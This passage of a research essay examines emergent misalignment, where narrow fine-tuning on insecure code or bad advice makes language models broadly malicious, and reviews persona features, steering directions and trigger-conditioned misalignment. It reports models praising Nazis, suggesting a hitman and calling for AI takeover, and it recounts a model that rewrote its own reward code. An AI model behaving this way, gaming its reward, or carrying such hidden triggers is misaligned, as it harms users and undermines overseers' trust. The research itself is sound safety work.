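With this many examples, 0.552 and 0.431 are both too far from 0.5 to be sampling noise among the code examples, but one is above 0.5 and the other is below it. A researcher making this measurement in 2024 would have found no clear warning. Even the Qwen result is hard to interpret, because a 14-billion-weight Qwen model without the harmful training scored 0.590, almost as high as the 32-billion-weight model scored after it.

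The method may have missed something because Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of each model and compressed the gradients heavily. Still, the result weakens the argument from a single step. If the linear approximation held throughout training on insecure code, the gradients at the start would largely determine how far the effect spread. But in Mistral, at least, the match appeared during training. We can't tell from the high score afterwards what caused the link, since by then the model had already learned to produce both insecure code and malicious answers.

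### Editing one fact

ROME, the rank-one editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, shows how narrow a read vector can be. To change a fact about a person, ROME computes k, the average input to one MLP matrix at the last token of the person's name. Using k as the read vector would give the broad solution from the worked example. ROME instead uses C⁻¹k, where C measures how strongly the matrix's inputs vary along each direction in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions that are common in ordinary text. Of all read vectors that respond equally strongly to k, C⁻¹k has the smallest average squared response to the sample. Applying the same requirement to the two toy prompts instead of Wikipedia gives the narrow solution, (0.32, 1.05, −0.95).

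The correction makes a large practical difference. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, gave the higher probability to the true answer about neighbouring subjects in 83% of cases before editing, 79% after a ROME edit, and 10% after plain fine-tuning of one layer on the same fact.

Later tests found side effects that these figures had missed. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, placed the edited sentence in front of each test prompt. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, for example, a smaller model that had just read about the Louvre also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". For GPT-J, they obtained these scores:

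| Version of GPT-J | True answer preferred | With the edited sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned, with a cap on weight changes | 79% | 54% |

The extra sentence worsens even the unedited model's answers, but it does much more harm after a ROME edit. A likely reason is that the read vector responds to "Louvre", as intended, and the update then writes "Rome" strongly into the residual stream at that token. Attention heads can carry this information to later tokens, including tokens in a sentence about someone else, so a narrow read vector protects only text that doesn't mention the subject.

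It also does little to protect other facts about the same subject. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, edited facts such as an athlete's team, then tested neighbouring facts such as the athlete's nationality. After ROME edits, GPT-J's answers went from right to wrong for 66% of the facts that should have stayed the same, and four other editing methods did similar damage. The damage was more frequent when the inputs for the edited and neighbouring facts were more alike, although this is only a correlation. Most of the difference from the earlier tests is probably because those tests used other subjects, whose names the read vector hardly matches.

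Edits are also often too narrow. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that the main methods often fail to update facts that follow from the edited one. A rank-one edit's read vector responds to similar activations, not to logical connections, so the edit can change outputs it shouldn't and still miss facts that the new one implies.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) provides some evidence that ordinary training can produce selective read vectors too. A rank-one adapter for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Individual adapter directions responded to specific, recognisable features of the reasoning. It is less clear what the adapter's outputs do, because attempts to steer the model with those directions were inconclusive.

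### Adapters that act like a constant vector

Training can also produce an update that acts almost everywhere. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model draws conclusions that its fine-tuning data never state. In one case, the model is trained on examples that always choose a risky option over a safe one. The options aren't labelled as risky or safe, but the model can later report that it likes risk. In another, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and real cities can work out which city the codename stands for.

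The team trained rank-64 adapters on Google's Gemma 3 12B. An adapter on a single MLP matrix in layer 22 worked as well for the risk task as adapters on every layer. They then recorded the vectors this adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have added vectors in up to 64 independent directions, but it used essentially the same one on both texts.

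In the worked example, a read vector of (0.67, 0, 0) acts like an added constant. It gives a response of 2 on both prompts, a spill of 100%, and is only 5% longer than the vector that gradient descent finds. When the shared part is large, the shortest solution is already close to adding a constant.

An adapter could write along one direction and still vary how much it writes, so a shared direction doesn't prove that the amount is constant. To test this, Wang and colleagues extracted the direction from the adapters, fixed its strength and added it to the model regardless of the input. On a task where the model had to describe a numerical function from examples of its inputs and outputs, the fixed vector matched the adapters in early layers, but its results varied more and generalised less well. Adjusting the strength to the input therefore seems to help. Vectors that the team trained from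 scratch did as well as the adapters or better on the risk, function and city tasks. For functions and cities, however, the team added the vector only at the codename, so the vector was constant but the researchers chose where it applied.

The vectors for the risk task were partly interpretable. For the model that learned to choose safe options, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". On the functions task, retraining with different random seeds produced vectors that were not very similar to one another, so training did not have to find one particular direction.

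A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They always added the same vector at the last token, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They think the vector changes the attention queries at that token so that the heads attend to the trigger if the prompt contains it. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and the model could not report that it had a trigger. Still, the result means that an update that adds the same vector on every input can have a narrow effect on behaviour.

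## Did the findings before 2025 predict broad effects from narrow data?

How far a fine-tuning update spreads depends on what the model already contains and on which of many possible solutions training finds. By the end of 2024, researchers knew a fair amount about what models contain, but they had hardly studied which solution training finds when the data are narrow and bad. An argument from the earlier findings to broad effects needs four premises:

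1. Fine-tuning is cheap, because a small, low-dimensional update is enough to learn a typical task.
2. Fine-tuning reuses mechanisms that pretraining built.
3. Those mechanisms include trait directions, such as one for malice.
4. On narrow bad data, moving along a trait direction lowers the training loss more cheaply than a change confined to the topic.

The prediction depends mostly on the last premise. If it is true, training on bad data should have broad effects even when every weight can change. Without it, the other three premises are compatible with a change limited to the topic of the data.

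The claims that fine-tuning needs only small low-rank updates and reuses existing mechanisms had solid but limited support. Such updates were enough for many ordinary tasks, but training on code without a rank limit didn't produce low-rank updates, and most work on reuse covered single skills. How far reuse extends is still unsettled. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training mostly refines a character the model learned in pretraining. But they also say it is very poorly understood whether such training only draws out existing abilities. They cite evidence on both sides: language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

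### Trait directions and simulated characters

The best early evidence for trait directions came from activation steering, in which researchers add such a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues took GPT-2 XL's activations for the word "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added a multiple of the difference at an early layer. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with affectionate text.

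In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues gave chat models contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or dishonest, and extracted the main direction in which the activations differed. They used such directions to monitor and control honesty, emotion, immoral behaviour and power-seeking. Soon afterwards, Nina Rimsky and colleagues computed vectors for flattery, "survival instinct" and other traits from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Adding these vectors to Llama 2 chat models also changed their free-form answers.

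These experiments made it likely that trait directions exist, but they didn't show that fine-tuning would use them. The researchers picked contrasting examples to isolate a trait, and narrow training data don't isolate one in this way. Most of the tests used chat models, so the directions could have come from later training instead of pretraining. The toxicity vector that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 was better evidence that pretraining produces such directions, because GPT-2 had received no safety training.

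One reason to expect such directions was the view that language models simulate characters, versions of which Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. To predict the next line of a forum argument or a novel, a model has to infer what sort of person is writing or speaking. Pretraining therefore teaches the model many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, traits should occur together, because a person in the training text who deceives people in one setting is more likely to deceive people in another.

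Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect* came fairly close to warning of broad effects from narrow data. Nardo argued that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. But the essay was mainly about conversations that make a chatbot switch to the opposite character, not about fine-tuning on a narrow task.

The closest experiment was Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison and colleagues rewarded a model for easy ways of gaming its tasks, such as flattery. The model occasionally went on to rewrite the code that computed its reward. Misbehaviour could therefore spread beyond the tasks used in training, but it did so rarely, and only to another way of gaming a score.

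### The missing comparison

Nobody had measured whether shifting a general trait takes a smaller weight change than changing behavior on only one topic. In the worked example with medical and unrelated prompts, the narrow solution required a much larger weight change than the broad one only when the two kinds of prompts had a lot in common. It was not known whether they did in real models.

A direct test would be to train a model twice on the same bad data, once without restrictions and once with a penalty for changing answers on other topics. Comparing the two runs' training losses and update sizes would show how much higher a loss or larger an update the narrow solution requires. This test was feasible in 2024, but the published work did not include it. Luxi He and colleagues had used gradients to find data that weaken refusals, and Meng and colleagues had built narrow updates by formula,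 without asking which kind of solution ordinary training prefers.

After the discovery, researchers offered arguments for the premise. In an April 2025 talk about Betley and colleagues' work, Owain Evans, who supervised it, suggested that each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code than a well-meaning one. Evans acknowledged that malice limited to coding prompts would fit the data just as well. But every training example shows bad behaviour, so nothing in the data pushes the model to stay well-behaved elsewhere. This explains why training can produce a broad change, but not why it would produce a broad change rather than a narrow one.

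Marks and colleagues argue by analogy, not from measurements, that deep learning probably favours reusing existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the forelimb bones of vertebrates instead of inventing new structures. Soligo (2025) presented some metrics to help explain why models generalise one way and not another, but cautioned that they lack a strong theoretical basis and that nobody had validated them for prediction.

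Some later evidence suggests that the narrow solution is hard to reach by accident. Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and dataset, and none gave a similar or lower training loss while also improving behaviour on other topics. But a schedule changes only how fast training moves at each point, and changing the data or the loss function might still lead to a narrow solution.

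### Three predictions from the same findings

Without the cost comparison, the findings from before 2025 supported three different predictions about a model fine-tuned to write insecure code.

The letter-counting models of Jain and colleagues and the success of narrow fact edits implied that fine-tuning would add a local wrapper. Such a wrapper would change the code the model writes without affecting its other behavior.

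Erosion of safety training would make the model comply with harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals, and that even harmless datasets weakened safety training somewhat. If safety training is a small change that later training easily undoes, then training on insecure code should undo it too.

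Amplifying an existing mechanism would change the model's character on every topic. This follows from the simulator view, research on steering vectors, and the finding that preference training made GPT-2 less toxic on prompts unlike its training data.

The three accounts differ on several tests:

| Test | Local wrapper | Erosion | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions unrelated to code | No change | Little change | Malicious answers |
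| Harmful requests | Refusals as before | More compliance | Could go either way |
| Training on secure code | No change | Perhaps slight erosion | No change |
| The same insecure code, but at the user's request | No change outside code | Similar erosion | Little or no change |
| Insecure code only after a trigger | Change only in code | Erosion even without the trigger | Malicious answers, perhaps only after the trigger |
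| A base model without safety training | No change outside code | Nothing to erode | Malicious answers |

These predictions are reconstructions, and hindsight has probably made them more specific than they would have been in 2024. The amplification prediction is the least definite of the three about harmful requests, because a malicious character might help with a crime or refuse just to be unhelpful.

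### Training GPT-4o to write insecure code

The discovery was an accident. According to Jan Betley, the team had trained models to write insecure code for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When asked about human values, these models reported being less aligned with them, so the team checked whether this was true.

For the main experiment, Betley and colleagues adapted 6,000 coding tasks from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of hidden behaviour in language models. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant answered, without comment, with code that contained a security flaw. One answer copied a file as requested but also gave every user of the computer permission to change it. The team removed mentions of security from the prompts, so the user never asked for the flaw or learned of it.

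After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whom it would invite to a dinner party, and what to do about boredom. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm. After the team discarded incoherent answers, the rate of harmful answers was 20% for the fine-tuned model and zero for the original. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, for example, and suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman.

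It also did much worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and on Machiavelli, which measures unethical choices in social situations. A purely local wrapper can't explain this. Amplification predicts the malicious answers, but erosion fits them poorly because the eight questions don't ask for anything a safe model would refuse.

The frequency of the effect varies widely. Betley and colleagues found almost none in weaker OpenAI models, but a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer model. Because the eight questions were selected, the rates on them show that the effect exists but not how often a user would encounter it. The team also tested 48 preregistered questions. One of Nature's referees pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 3% of these or fewer. The team replied with results for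 GPT-4.1, which had much higher rates.

When the team asked the same questions but required answers in the form of Python code, all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no effect before, gave misaligned answers more often. This fits a broad shift that is strongest near the training data rather than a uniform change of character.

The order of learning also suggests a mixture. When copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, were trained on either insecure or secure code, their coding behaviour diverged within about the first 40 steps. Their probabilities of choosing misaligned answers diverged only after that. Both kinds of change then continued, so the team doubted that stopping early could prevent the misalignment while keeping the coding behaviour.

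### What the controls ruled out

Models trained the same way on secure versions of the code showed no such misalignment, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. This also counts against the simple explanation that any further training erodes safety.

For a stronger test of erosion, the team used a published method to fine-tune models to comply with harmful requests. These "jailbroken" models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly refused harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to harmless questions. Since each behaviour can appear largely without the other, loss of refusals is unlikely to cause the malicious answers.

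However, training a model to help with harm may also shift its character, at least in some cases. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans described models that Anthropic had trained for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones. Some of them turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended.

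In another control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for code with a security flaw and gave a harmless reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on this data showed almost no broad misalignment, so exposure to faulty code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues concluded that misalignment depends on the intent the training examples imply. This result favours amplification, because an assistant that grants a reasonable request gives no sign of malice.

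Nature's second referee thought this explanation treated the model too much like a person. The educational prompts might just supply strong harmless cues that override the effect of the insecure code. The control is also less clean than it first seemed. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the misalignment goes away "for the most part", with a complication the team calls conditional misalignment. He has since posted a study of this complication, and according to its subtitle, mitigations can hide the effect behind contextual cues. If that applies here, the educational prompts may have tied some of the misalignment to particular contexts instead of preventing it.

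The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. The model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, but then it was misaligned even on questions unrelated to code. This is hard to reconcile with erosion, since safety training that had worn away would be missing with or without the trigger. A local wrapper can't explain the spread to other topics. The result fits a modified form of amplification in which a model learns when to shift its character. It also shows that training can limit the effect to certain conditions when the data include examples both with and without those conditions.

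Training on number sequences instead of code gave a similar result. The team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, then removed that instruction and used the 14,927 resulting sequences as training data. Many contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained models gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data. Two sets of control models, trained on sequences that GPT-4o produced with no instruction or with an instruction to be helpful, gave almost none. Reversing specific safety rules seems unlikely to have caused this, because developers have little reason to cover number sequences in safety training. But the data came from a model playing an evil character, so they may have carried traces of that character beyond the recognisable numbers.

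Base models provide the most direct test of erosion because they have no safety training to lose. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the open base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a template for a small web application. Many otherwise harmless answers contained security flaws, so they also tightened the coherence filter and checked by hand that the remaining answers were usually misaligned in other ways too. Base models trained on secure code did not show a high rate of misaligned answers, but those trained on insecure code did, and they gave such answers more often than the chat versions did.

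The template made the test resemble the training data, and some answers, such as a script that tells a website's visitors to join a cult, count as both insecure code and misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) avoided this problem and also found the effect in models that had not received safety training. Erosion of safety training therefore cannot be the only cause, though it could still contribute in models that have had such training.

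### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know about the result. Evans said when announcing the paper that these researchers read a long list of possible experimental findings that included the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) saw this as a sign of an alarming gap in the understanding of alignment.

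The survey is better evidence than anyone's later memory of what they would have predicted. It was also an easier test than predicting the result unprompted, because respondents only had to recognise the result as plausible when they saw it. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey", and neither of Evans's descriptions gives the number of respondents or their ratings. Ratings of surprise are also not probabilities, and praise for Hitler may surprise people even if they expect some general decline in behaviour.

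The survey also measured what researchers believed rather than what the evidence implied. Researchers may have known about steering vectors without connecting them to fine-tuning on code. The responses therefore show that the inference was not obvious, but they don't show whether it was sound.

### Refusal and the hindsight dispute

When the result became public, some commentators said it was to be expected, and others replied that nobody had predicted it. Nature's referees were similarly divided. The first called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". The second argued in the *Peer Review File* that the single refusal direction found in 2024 had already made the result unsurprising, because training on a narrow dataset could remove a model's refusal on other subjects too.

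The team answered that refusal concerns misuse, where a person makes a harmful request, while emergent misalignment appears when the request is harmless. The controls support this answer. If losing refusals were enough to explain emergent misalignment, the jailbroken models should have been the most malicious and the insecure-code models should have stopped refusing, but neither happened.

The refusal result is less directly relevant. It showed that a single direction can control a behaviour across many subjects, and Betley and colleagues cite it for that reason when they discuss possible causes. It made trait directions more plausible, but gave no reason to think that training on code would move a model along one. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* notes that earlier work had found safety training easy to undo, but its main explanation is the variety of characters that a model already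 contains.

### The argument from characters

The simulator view offers a better case that the result was predictable. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In symbols:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(data | character)

A character becomes more probable if it was already common and would often give the answers in the data. The table applies this rule to training on insecure code, using four possible characters and invented numbers. The third column gives the chance that each character leaves a hidden flaw in any one answer.

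| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of a hidden flaw | After 3 flawed answers | After 10 flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and careful | 90% | 1% | under 0.1% | about 0% |
| Well-meaning but careless | 9% | 20% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Malicious in general | 0.9% | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 50% | 6% | 10% |

The generally malicious character starts out nine times as probable as the one that is malicious only in code, and that ratio stays the same after any number of examples because both would write the same code. Evans gave 80,000 Hours a similar explanation, saying that an assistant that is ethical about everything except Python would be a very odd personality, and that pretraining data would hardly contain one.

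The same rule explains the educational control. If the user asks for a flaw, a helpful character is about as likely to include it as a malicious one, so training on the example barely changes the probability of either character.

But the argument depends heavily on numbers that nobody had measured. If careless programmers left such flaws 50% of the time too, the probability of the well-meaning but careless character would end up at 90%, and the trained model should mostly be sloppy instead of malicious. One critic made this point about the simulator view, and argued that insecure code is common, that most people who write it mean no harm, and that a result with no broad misalignment would have seemed just as natural. Defenders reply that the flaws in the training data look deliberate. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples loosen a file's permissions when nobody asked for that.

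The rule also fails if taken literally. After 6,000 examples, it would make the generally malicious character about 90% probable, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 20% of the selected questions. The rule gives a reason to expect a shift towards malice, but it doesn't predict the size of the shift or which models will show it. Evans also noted that neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorised behaviour, so a rule about which characters are common in text may not predict how training changes the weights.

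Other researchers said the result fitted their expectation that training would generalise in strange ways. Almost any outcome would fit that expectation, so it barely counts as a prediction of this one. It also didn't suggest that the model would misbehave more like a cartoon villain than like a system with alien goals.

Evans mentioned no earlier theory or argument that had predicted the result when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. The parts of such an argument existed by the end of 2024, and together they made a broad change of character a serious possibility that was easy to test. They did not make it more likely than a local wrapper or erosion, because that depended on how common different characters are in pretraining data and what training changes most easily, and researchers had measured neither.

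A later experiment is harder to explain without learned characters. Marks and colleagues describe a model that Betley's team trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. Neither malice nor the loss of safety training obviously contributed to this. But the team ran the experiment after the insecure-code result, when it already had reason to look for such effects. The experiment therefore supports the argument from characters, but doesn't show that anyone could have relied on that argument in 2024.

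## Did narrow training act through directions that were already there?

On the amplification account, a trait direction for something like malice exists before the bad training, the training strengthens it, and the broad misbehaviour depends on it. A direction found in an already misaligned model could have been created by the training, so better tests look for it beforehand, or block it during training to see whether the misbehaviour still appears. Researchers ran both kinds of test in 2025 and 2026. The results mostly support amplification, but the most direct experiment used only one model, and training seems to shift several related directions at once.

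### A persona feature in GPT-4o

Like Chopra's study of safety training, OpenAI's 2025 study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

The OpenAI team fitted an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They fine-tuned the chat version of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then used 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers to compare feature activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most and added each one's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. Ten stood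 out for causing misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The team named the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. One example in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is a wartime transcript of a German fighter pilot joking about firing on a crowd. In chats, the feature activates when users try to jailbreak the model by asking it to play an unrestricted character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely after training on insecure code but less so after training on bad legal advice. The feature's activation also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until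 the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, so this direction very likely existed before the fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the fine-tuning worked through it. The team selected the feature partly because it could steer GPT-4o, so its success at steering is only weak evidence that the fine-tuning used it. Subtracting a malice direction might also reduce malicious answers regardless of their cause.

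The team's experiments with reinforcement learning add some indirect support. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Rewards carry too little information to describe a malicious character in detail, so the team suspects that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

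OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, covers the features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is active on explanatory web text and at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. But subtracting such features from the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Training on bad advice therefore seems to weaken the helpful assistant character as well as strengthen a malicious one, and the weakening alone doesn't explain the misalignment.

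### Misalignment from a single read-write pair

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced misaligned models by fine-tuning open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. These models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, and the misalignment appeared in smaller models, with as few as 0.5 billion weights. A single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it.

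The adapter sits where one MLP layer writes to the residual stream, and it can add only multiples of a single write vector, b. The misaligned models' answers included sexism, illegal ways to make money and calls for AI to take over. One vector can't encode all of this, so it must have come from the rest of the model, whose weights stayed frozen. This is good evidence that the training reused mechanisms the model already had, though it doesn't show that b lies along a direction the original model uses.

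Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a common direction in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained a version on bad medical advice with nine rank-one adapters and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. With the result v scaled to length one, they removed it from each activation h:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

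Removing a single direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same direction from a model trained on extreme sports with 336 adapters of rank 32 cut them from 20.2% to 4.5%. Adding directions of this kind to the original chat model caused up to half of its answers to become misaligned.

However, when the team trained just one rank-one adapter, its write vector b had a cosine of only 0.04 with the main direction at the same layer, even though both vectors cause misalignment. Activations in this model have 5,120 dimensions, so two random vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in size.

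Soligo and colleagues found evidence for two explanations, which could both be true. The vectors may share a small component that affects misalignment, while much of the rest of each vector has little effect. Deleting the main direction from b lowered misalignment by 30%, even though a cosine of 0.04 means that this direction accounts for only 0.16% of b's squared length. The vectors may also have similar effects once later layers have processed them. When the team added each vector separately to the original model, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine of 0.42. Fine-tuning can apparently amplify a trait direction even when the weight updates barely point along it, so comparing the two could easily miss the amplification.

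In the nine-adapter model, six adapters seemed to carry general misalignment, but two seemed specific to medicine. When the team strengthened those two and reversed the other six, only 13% of answers were misaligned, but 30% discussed medicine even though none of the questions mentioned it.

Separate training runs also converge on the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on the three kinds of bad advice. They copied each head's output from a misaligned model into the original one and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then gave each misaligned model the original model's outputs for its top five heads, and compared this with restoring random heads from the same layers:

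| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions. The medical model had also written the example answers that Haseeb and Tahir used to find the heads in all three models, which may have increased the overlap.

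Convergence would be surprising if each run created a new mechanism. But all the runs started from the same model and trained on advice in the same question-and-answer format, so the similar data could explain part of the convergence.

### Tracing the directions into pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for trait directions in saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Because base models don't reliably follow an instruction to act evil, the team described a character called Alex, who was either malicious or harmless, and had the model continue the text. They then took the usual difference between the average activations for the two versions.

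An "evil" direction that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may have formed earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text. Directions for other traits developed at different rates, and one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early directions still worked when added to the finished chat model, and a second open model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

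Moskvoretskii and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the same direction persists through all later training. The earliest directions had a cosine of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which is far above chance but still an angle of more than 70 degrees. Part of the early direction evidently survives, and pretraining then adds a lot to it. The result also doesn't show that training on bad advice or insecure code acts on these directions, because the team extracted them using descriptions of a character.

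Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and used sparse autoencoders to compare them with copies trained on good answers in the same fields. From the features that had shifted most, they picked about 30 per model that seemed related to jailbreaks, manipulation, refusal and similar themes. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when strengthened in aligned models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning had reached at most 35% in any of the models. Random features from the same strongly shifted group had almost no effect.

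However, the features that shifted most during training were not the ones that steered best. If fine-tuning only turned up the features that control misalignment, the two rankings should have had something in common. Many of the features that shifted most concerned things like conversation structure, which suggests that features related to malice are a small part of what fine-tuning changes.

The team next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that caused misalignment. Stories about villains, domination and harmful plans recurred among the top documents. All the documents came from an open collection used in place of the models' real pretraining data, which the developers have not published. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

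Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Vetter and colleagues think the response format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. If it is the format, this would fit the argument from characters, because a villainous answer from the assistant is much stronger evidence of what the assistant is like than a story about a villain.

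### A subspace chosen before the bad training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is the most direct test of amplification so far. Nadaf extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fixed them in advance, and tested whether bad training depended on them.

To find the directions, Nadaf first had the model write answers under a neutral instruction. The model then read each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came only from the description. Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains, including code, and kept the four main directions for each domain.

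The next step was to measure how much these four-dimensional subspaces overlap. If u₁ to u₄ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace and w₁ to w₄ span another, then

overlap = ¼ × the sum of (uᵢ · wⱼ)² over all 16 pairs

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.513 across pairs of domains. For random subspaces it would be 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the measured overlap is 657 times the level expected by chance.

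That multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because similar descriptions of the speaker should have similar effects in every domain. When Nadaf contrasted writing styles in the same way, the overlap between domains was even higher, at 0.801. A more informative result is that the persona directions shared across domains had an overlap of only 0.182 with the shared style directions. The persona subspace is therefore mostly something other than writing style.

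### What the first training step does

Nadaf also tested whether the very first step of training on insecure code already pushes the model towards broad misalignment. The test used questions unrelated to code, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The margin M is the average log-probability of the misaligned answers minus that of the aligned ones. With Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, the first step moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the training loss L. The step's initial effect on the margin is therefore proportional to

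∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L)

The effect was larger for insecure code than for the same code with an educational reason, as the intent explanation predicts. The difference was positive for 69% of the 75 questions, but it amounted to only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets had in common. Other data complicated the picture further:

| Data for the first step | Cosine between the step and ∇M |
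|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Harmless chat pushed the model towards the misaligned answers more than insecure code did. A developer who used this measure to screen datasets would have flagged the harmless chat rather than the insecure code. Reddy and colleagues also found no clear warning when they compared gradients before training.

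The first step did predict how far the margin for each question would move over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But it did so for the educational code too, so it mostly identified questions whose margins move easily under any training. The test also compares gradients over all the trainable weights, not within the persona subspace, so it can't show that the first step acts through that subspace.

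### Removing and adding the subspace

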